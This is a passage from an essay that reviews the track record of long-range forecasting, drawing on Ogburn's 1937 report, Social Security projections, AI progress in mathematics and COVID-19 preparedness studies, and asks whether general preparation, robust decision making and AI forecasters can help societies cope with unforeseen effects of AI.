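All three writers did worse when predicting what people would do with a technology. Clarke's gap, taken alone, is small enough to be chance, and the predictions about society may have been bolder or harder to judge. Still, this is the closest to a direct comparison in the scored records.

Some social predictions were very good. In 1964 Arthur C. Clarke wrote that in perhaps fifty years people would be able to do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. That year Isaac Asimov foresaw telephones with screens on which people could read documents and books, but he also wrongly expected cars to float a foot or two above the ground.

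Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) tested political forecasts more carefully in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for border changes, including secessions.

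The researchers scored each forecast by (f − x)², where f is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For an event that happened, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. Experts did better than the others on nuclear weapons, averaging 0.034 against 0.057, but not on borders, where they averaged 0.097 against 0.092.

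A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how well the forecasters distinguished events that happened from those that did not. If one expert forecast at a range of 25 years were picked at random for a country that went on to declare nuclear weapons, and another for a country that did not, the first would be higher 97 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for the other forecasters was 89 per cent, and guessing would give 50. For forecasts about borders, the figure fell from 86 per cent at 5 years to 75 per cent at 25.

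These results show that some political forecasts can be useful 25 years ahead. But the experts' success depends on only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and the experts gave Iran a 52 per cent chance on average. Tetlock and his colleagues also chose topics that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that the spread of nuclear weapons was easier to predict than border changes because a country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and an expert can check for them. Borders change for many different reasons. The social effects of a new technology are probably more like border changes, because they depend on what governments, companies and families each decide to do.

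In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 25 or more countries might get nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and by 2023 nine countries had nuclear weapons. Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, or governments may have prevented the outcome because they feared it, which would fit Merton's point that predictions can change behaviour.

### Problems with the scores

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for records that would show how far ahead people can forecast, but found it difficult to learn much from them. Many forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, for example, someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how reliable. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion.

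Most forecasters also fail to say how confident they are, so it is hard to judge their results. Being right half the time is good for someone who claimed to be 50 per cent sure, but bad for someone who claimed to be 90 per cent sure. It is also hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were, since there is rarely a simple method to compare them with. For example, several of Heinlein's successes were predictions that things which are probably impossible, such as time travel, would not happen. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers.

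Muehlhauser complains that most arguments on this subject rely on a few famous examples, chosen because they look brilliant or foolish. Studies that score forecasts reduce this problem but do not remove it. Kott and Perconti excluded vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible by 2020, if research goes well" became a plain prediction.

Hindsight is another problem, though Muehlhauser does not list it. Psychologists have found that people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A scorer who owns a smartphone may also read more into Asimov's telephone screen than Asimov meant. Arb's scorers judged decades later how surprising each prediction had been at the time, so hindsight could also have affected their difficulty ratings.

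All these records share a more serious gap when used to judge what today's lists leave out. They give the share of predictions that came true, not the share of later developments that anyone had predicted. A score of 0.76 on 81 forecasts is about 62 successes. With that same score, the forecasters would have named about 76 per cent of the important military technologies if 20 others had appeared by 2020, but only 24 per cent if 200 others had. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count the technologies that forecasters missed and say that such studies rarely do. They also left out their sources' predictions about how wars would be fought, which were the closest to social effects.

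### The American report of 1937

In 1937, a committee led by the sociologist William Ogburn published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a US government-funded attempt to foresee how inventions would affect society. It named 13 inventions that might soon come into wide use and change how people lived and worked. They included television, plastics, air conditioning, synthetic rubber, fax machines and the mechanical cotton picker. Most of the 13 became common, although petrol made from coal and crops grown in trays of liquid remained minor in the United States.

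The committee did best on the cotton picker. Picking cotton by hand employed a large part of the rural South, and the committee asked whether a machine would lead these workers to move to northern and western cities. Over the next three decades, machines took over almost the whole harvest, and millions of Black Americans left the South. The committee was right about the migration, but the machine was only one of its causes, because many people left for factory jobs before the machine was common.

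The committee missed nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, jet engines and electronic computers, all of which were in use by the end of 1945. Nobody could have expected it to foresee nuclear energy, since physicists did not discover fission until late 1938. But Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, Frank Whittle first ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937, Alan Turing had just published his design for a universal computing machine, and Britain was already secretly building radar stations. These early signs were hard to tell from hundreds of others that led nowhere.

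Ogburn thought governments would usually have time to prepare for an invention's social effects, because on average these came about 30 years after the invention's origins. Nuclear fission went from laboratory discovery to the bombing of Hiroshima in less than seven years, though the war sped up the work. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, Ogburn's 30-year average would shrink to three years.

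### What the first pension planners expected

The rise in life expectancy during the 20th century is a second test, and the one most like a treatment for ageing. Governments with state pensions had to estimate how many old people there would be. The demographer Ronald Lee, quoted in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, says population projections lead to "painful decisions" about taxes and the retirement age, so people need to know how uncertain the projections are.

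The planners of American Social Security, which became law in 1935, projected the population to the end of the century. They predicted almost exactly the share of Americans who would be 65 or over in 1990, about 12.6 per cent. But they underestimated both the number of older people and the total population. They expected about 19 million people aged 65 or over in a population of 151 million, and there were 31 million in a population of 249 million.

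The planners had made two large mistakes that cancelled out. They thought the population would almost stop growing, because birth rates had fallen during the Depression, and they did not foresee the baby boom. They also expected too few people to reach old age. Everyone who was 65 or over in 1990 was at least ten years old in 1935, so later births cannot explain the 12 million people missing from the forecast. Death rates fell further than the planners had assumed, and some of the older people had immigrated after 1935. In 1940 an American woman of 65 could expect to live about 15 more years, and by 1990 almost 20.

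It would have been even harder to predict how people and governments responded. For decades, politicians lowered pension ages as lives grew longer, when they might have been expected to raise them. Germany set its pension age at 70 in 1889 and lowered it to 65 in 1916. Britain began paying pensions at 70 in 1909 and lowered the age to 65 in the 1920s. The United States let women claim a reduced pension at 62 from 1956, and men from 1961.

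People also stopped working earlier. In 1930 more than half of American men aged 65 and over still had jobs, but by 1990 only about one in six did. The planners partly intended this, because they wanted old workers to make room for young ones. But their tables of numbers and costs could not show that a long, paid retirement would become a normal stage of life, with its own towns and a powerful lobby.

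This is a reason for caution about calculations of what would happen if people lived to 150. Even if a pension system needed people to work until 117, governments might not ask them to. The earlier rise in lifespan took a century, which gave politicians time to correct their mistakes. Many countries have raised their pension ages since the 1980s.

### Mathematics in 2026

AI's progress in mathematics is a more recent test of foresight. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2016 when AI would routinely choose and prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. The middle estimate was an even chance by around 2059. In 2022 two well-known writers on AI risk estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Paul Christiano put it at about 8 per cent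 and Eliezer Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

MacAskill and Moorhouse correctly predicted in March 2025 that AI would speed up mathematics more than fields that need slow experiments, but they did not say when it would solve any particular problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. In November it released a proof that the fastest way to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Experts were also wrong about how soon AI would find the answer.

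The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast partly because of this progress. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

He may be right, but the step from mathematics to other fields is uncertain. A computer can check a proof in minutes, which makes it easy to train AI on mathematics, while a new medicine needs years of trials. The surprise also came in a field that depends on computing, where older forecasts had done best. AI's abilities did not follow a steady trend as the price of computing had. Kahn and Wiener mostly expected too much and the researchers of 2016 too little, so moving every date in today's forecasts in the same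 direction would not correct them.

All these forecasts were about what AI would be able to do. They did not address how it would affect mathematicians, universities and the sciences that use their work, and the proofs do not show that either.

### Why the record gives no percentage

This history can't give a reliable estimate of how much today's lists of AI's effects leave out, because the share missed depends on which later developments are counted. The 1937 report named 13 inventions and missed five major ones, or 28 per cent of the 18. Adding the transistor, the contraceptive pill, the laser, the communications satellite and the structure of DNA, which were all known by 1962, would raise the share missed to 10 of 23, or 43 per cent. A longer period or a lower standard for what counts as major would raise it further.

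Social effects are even harder to count than inventions. In 1933 Ogburn and a colleague listed 150 effects of radio alone. Another writer could have combined these into ten or split them into a thousand. Any percentage of developments foreseen would also give nuclear weapons and fax machines equal weight.

Even an agreed figure for 1937 might not apply to AI. People who list AI's possible effects today can learn from earlier mistakes, and some have looked specifically for effects that could last for centuries. But AI may produce inventions much faster than 1930s laboratories did, and some of its effects may depend on sciences that do not exist yet.

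The evidence supports a weaker claim, that today's lists very probably leave out some effects as large as the ones they include. Ogburn's committee had official support and was looking for this kind of change, yet it missed five major technologies that arrived within a decade. This history is consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse's suspicion that nobody has imagined most of the coming technologies. It is also consistent with the view that people have already named most of them and will mainly be surprised by what they do.

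## Whether general preparation helps against surprises nobody named

If today's lists leave out effects of AI as large as the ones they include, people cannot prepare for every effect specifically. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend better decision-making partly because it could help with any surprise. Most evidence on whether such general measures work, and what they cost, comes from outside AI. The best test so far is the COVID-19 pandemic, because governments had prepared for pandemics without knowing which disease would come.

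### Choosing a policy without a forecast

Robust decision making is a way to choose a policy without first deciding which future is most likely. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed it at the RAND Corporation. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), they ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends a method for decisions where a single best estimate of the future would be unreliable. Analysts start with several possible policies and a computer model of what they affect. They run the model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions about things like growth, prices or lifespans. For each simulated future, they calculate a policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available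 policy would have done. Then they look for what the futures with high regret have in common, change the policy to cope with them, and test it again.

The pension age is a small example. Suppose the right age gives people one year of retirement for every three of work, which means 65 if people live to 80, 80 if they live to 100, and about 117 if they live to 150. One policy fixes the age at 65. Under another, parliament revises the age correctly up to 80, but voters refuse to go higher. A third automatically raises the age by one year for each year added to lifespans. The table gives the pension age under each policy, with the regret in years in brackets.

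| Policy | People live to 80 | People live to 100 | People live to 150 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 65 (0) | 65 (15) | 65 (34) | 34 |
| Revised by parliament | 65 (0) | 80 (0) | 80 (19) | 19 |
| Tied to life expectancy | 65 (0) | 85 (5) | 135 (0) | 5 |

If people live to 150, the automatic rule sets the age 18 years too high. Its regret is still zero, because the other two policies miss by more. Parliament's age of 80 is 37 years too low, so its regret is 37 − 18 = 19. The automatic rule has the smallest worst-case regret, and this comparison doesn't require estimating the probability that people will live to 150.

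The automatic rule in the table overshoots because it gives people no extra retirement. If the pension age instead rose by nine months for each extra year of life, it would be right in all three futures. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, recommend building this kind of adjustment into policies. Their example from climate policy is a safety valve that makes sure emissions fall but limits the cost.

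However, someone has to imagine the futures first. A computer can try thousands of values for the quantities in a model, but it will not add a quantity that the analysts left out. For example, if people lived to 100 but most could not work after 70, the improved rule would set the pension age at 80 and leave most people with neither wages nor a pension for ten years. A parliament could see the problem and choose 70. The rule's designers could prevent the gap by tying the pension age to healthy years, but only if they had thought of the possibility.

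This makes the method much better suited to half-identified effects than to unidentified ones. It can still give some protection against unidentified effects, because many different surprises can have the same result. Longer lives, a fall in the birth rate and mass unemployment would all leave fewer workers to support each pensioner. A pension system that could survive a large fall in workers per pensioner would be partly ready for any other cause of that fall, including one nobody had identified.

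### Vaccines for a disease nobody had named

In February 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X" to its list of diseases that most urgently needed research. The name stood for a serious epidemic caused by a germ not yet known to make people ill. COVID-19 appeared less than two years later.

Research on vaccines that scientists could quickly adapt helped more than any other preparation. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for a protein from the virus. The body's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To target a new virus, developers mainly have to change the instructions. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The fastest vaccine before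 that, against mumps, had taken about four years to develop.

Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues later estimated only 2.5 million up to 2024. Even the lower figure is large compared with the cost of the early research. Hussain Lalani and colleagues calculated in the *BMJ* that the US government had spent at least $337 million on research behind the mRNA vaccines before the pandemic. The International Monetary Fund expected the pandemic to cost the world almost $14 trillion in lost output by 2024. Spread over five years, that is more than $7 billion a day, so the research would have paid for itself by ending the losses one day sooner.

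This is one success, picked with hindsight. Governments also pay for general research that would have helped with surprises that never happen, and a fair estimate of the return would have to include those costs.

The preparation was also less general than the name "Disease X" suggests. SARS and MERS, two earlier diseases caused by coronaviruses, were already on the WHO's list. Scientists studying MERS had worked out how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and they used the same technique against COVID-19. An mRNA vaccine can carry instructions for almost any protein, but someone still has to know which protein to choose. After more than forty years of research, there is still no vaccine against HIV. Adaptable tools worked very well against a new member of a known virus family. That is weaker evidence that they would help with effects of AI that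 resemble nothing people have studied.

### Whether prepared countries did better

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, just before the pandemic, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first but then had far more deaths than many countries below it. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a study of the pandemic's first months, found that countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths per million people, though the correlation was weak (0.31, where 1 would be perfect).

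In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries more carefully, using data up to September 2021. They estimated how many people had caught the virus and what share of them had died, including cases and deaths missing from official figures. They adjusted for factors that governments could not quickly change, such as age, income and population density. None of the 12 preparedness measures they tested was meaningfully linked to either result.

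Countries had fewer infections if their people trusted one another and the government. If every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, infections worldwide might have been 40 per cent lower, with a range of 24 to 51 per cent. Matching Denmark's level of trust in government might have lowered them by 13 per cent. These estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison of countries cannot establish.

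Several later studies have defended the index. Part of the problem was that well-prepared countries counted their dead more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* examined deaths in the first 300 days after each country's first case. Each 10 per cent increase in index score was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths, but with 7 per cent fewer after adjusting for missing data and 10 per cent fewer after also adjusting for age. Only the last result was statistically significant.

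In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) compared countries' scores on the index with their excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at American rates. This ratio averaged 1.79 across 183 countries and, after adjusting for income, was 0.21 lower for every five points higher a country scored. But the link disappeared when they used estimates of excess deaths from the WHO or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index.

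Bollyky and colleagues had already adjusted for age and uncounted deaths, so those corrections cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree. The studies may disagree because they measured different outcomes.

Geography also matters. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths across 142 non-island countries and territories. One with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if it scored ten points higher. The 47 islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, and their scores made no difference. Many could close their borders. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* reports that five places that explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had about two fewer deaths per 100,000 than in normal times.

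The index may also partly measure wealth. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly faded when the researchers analyzed rich countries and emerging economies separately. With so few countries in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

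The studies agree most about the part of the index called "risk environment", which covers things like effective government, public confidence and inequality. It had the strongest link with lower deaths in both Ledesma's and Boyd's studies, and was one of only two parts that mattered in Jang's. It was also the only part still linked with lower deaths when Ledesma and colleagues used a different source of death data.

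This is encouraging for general preparation, because an effective and trusted government helps in almost any crisis, while a stock of masks helps in only a few. But none of these studies tested the effect of raising trust, and nobody knows how quickly a government could raise it. Trust would also do harm if a government used it to win support for a bad policy.

### Laws that expire, savings and early warnings

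Legislators can write a law so that it ends on a set date unless they renew it. This keeps options open, but temporary powers sometimes become permanent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress set 16 new surveillance powers to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, which the government had used to collect phone records in bulk, lapsed in 2020. In Britain, most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act of 2020 ended after two years as planned.

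Reviews also take work. In 1976 Colorado became the first American state to close public agencies automatically unless legislators renewed them. Most states adopted similar laws within a few years, but about a dozen later dropped or suspended them, partly because the reviews were expensive and closed few agencies.

An expiry date works best for a new power or a permission. It would suit a rule on who may sell a treatment for ageing, since nobody knows yet what the treatment will do. Putting one on a term limit would be a mistake, because a ruler who wanted to stay could wait for the limit to lapse. The time before expiry also has to match the pace of change. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, a law due to expire after five years would go through half a century of technological change before its first review.

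Financial reserves have a simpler record. Chile saved much of its income from high copper prices before the 2008 financial crisis, and its stabilisation fund held about $20 billion by the end of that year. The government spent roughly $9 billion of this in 2009 to support the economy. It had only needed to expect that copper prices would eventually fall, without predicting the crisis itself.

Savings could also give a government time to change its pension system. Even if a treatment prevented all deaths among pensioners, their number would take about 20 years to double, so a pension bill of 10 per cent of GDP would grow by 0.5 per cent of GDP each year. The extra cost would total 7.5 per cent of GDP over five years (0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 + 2.5), which a country could save in advance, and 27.5 per cent over ten. A reserve could cover a few years of political delay, but the government would still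 have to change the system. The cost of holding the reserve is whatever else the money could have earned or paid for.

Early warning is possible even for a problem without a name. In 1981 Sandra Ford, who handled requests for rare drugs at the US Centers for Disease Control, noticed that doctors were asking for unusual amounts of a drug for a rare pneumonia. This was one of the first signs of AIDS, though nobody had set up the drug service to find new diseases. But by then HIV had been spreading unnoticed in the United States for about a decade, because people usually fall ill years after they catch it. Many social effects of AI could be similarly slow to appear.

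The other part of the index that mattered in Jang's study was early detection. Counting deaths from all causes can help with this, because it reveals a rise whatever is killing people. Governments could watch for social effects of AI with similarly broad measures, such as birth rates, time spent with friends, the age of people in senior jobs and how long leaders stay in office. A sudden change would be a sign that something was happening, although finding the cause could take years, as it has with loneliness and AI companions.

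### AI forecasters

AI could also warn of surprises by making forecasts, and its forecasting has improved quickly. The website Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional human forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the humans led by 20 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is equivalent to the AI team giving the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the humans did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead has shrunk to 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. The result depends heavily on which systems are included, since a team of all 274 AI entrants finished 12 points behind the humans.

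A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how well the same people would have done on newer questions.

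Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. It adds that people could answer many of the questions from sports or climate records. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but both complaints are reasonable. The first complaint doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, because the professionals at Metaculus forecast every season and can discuss the questions with each other.

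Both comparisons use precise questions, and those on Metaculus have answers within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that there is less evidence on long-term changes to society or very strange events. In its example, two AI systems gave a 7 and an 8.8 per cent chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. These forecasts are similar, but nobody can check them until 2040.

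The low price may matter more than a small gain in accuracy. One of those answers took five minutes and cost $8, so a government could ask 10,000 questions about longer life for $80,000. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that officials need to know why something is likely and what would change it, and that AI could explore many alternatives for them. (He works with a company that sells AI forecasts.)

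But a forecaster answers a question only after someone has asked it. Good Judgment already uses AI to suggest questions too. The accuracy scores do not measure whether AI would think of an important effect that people had missed, which is the ability that matters most for unidentified effects.

### Paying for preparation and checking it

A finance minister could object that general preparation is too vague to fund. Nobody can count general readiness the way a health department counts the vaccines it has bought, so an agency could spend its budget for twenty years without showing that it had achieved anything.

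One reply is that drills can test whether general preparation works. Netflix, for example, uses a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its own servers at random, so engineers find out whether the service keeps working when they don't know in advance what will fail. A government could hold similar exercises in which officials learn of an invented crisis only when it begins, and outsiders time how long the officials take to recognise it and agree on a response.

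There is little evidence that drills improve real responses. Ledesma and colleagues found fewer deaths in countries that scored higher for practising their response plans, but the difference could be due to chance. A drill also achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. In 2016 about 950 British officials took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a flu pandemic and showed that the country could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry later concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans were mostly about flu. An exercise with an unfamiliar disease might have exposed that mistake.

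Real surprises are a better test. For each effect of AI that nobody planned for, an independent office could record when the effect became large enough to measure, when officials noticed it and when they acted on it. If general preparation works, the gaps between these dates should get shorter from one surprise to the next. An ordinary decade may have too few surprises to judge by, though an intelligence explosion would produce them faster.

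AI companions could be the first entry. The companion app Replika launched in 2017, nine years before Gallup's survey showed how common AI companions had become among young people.
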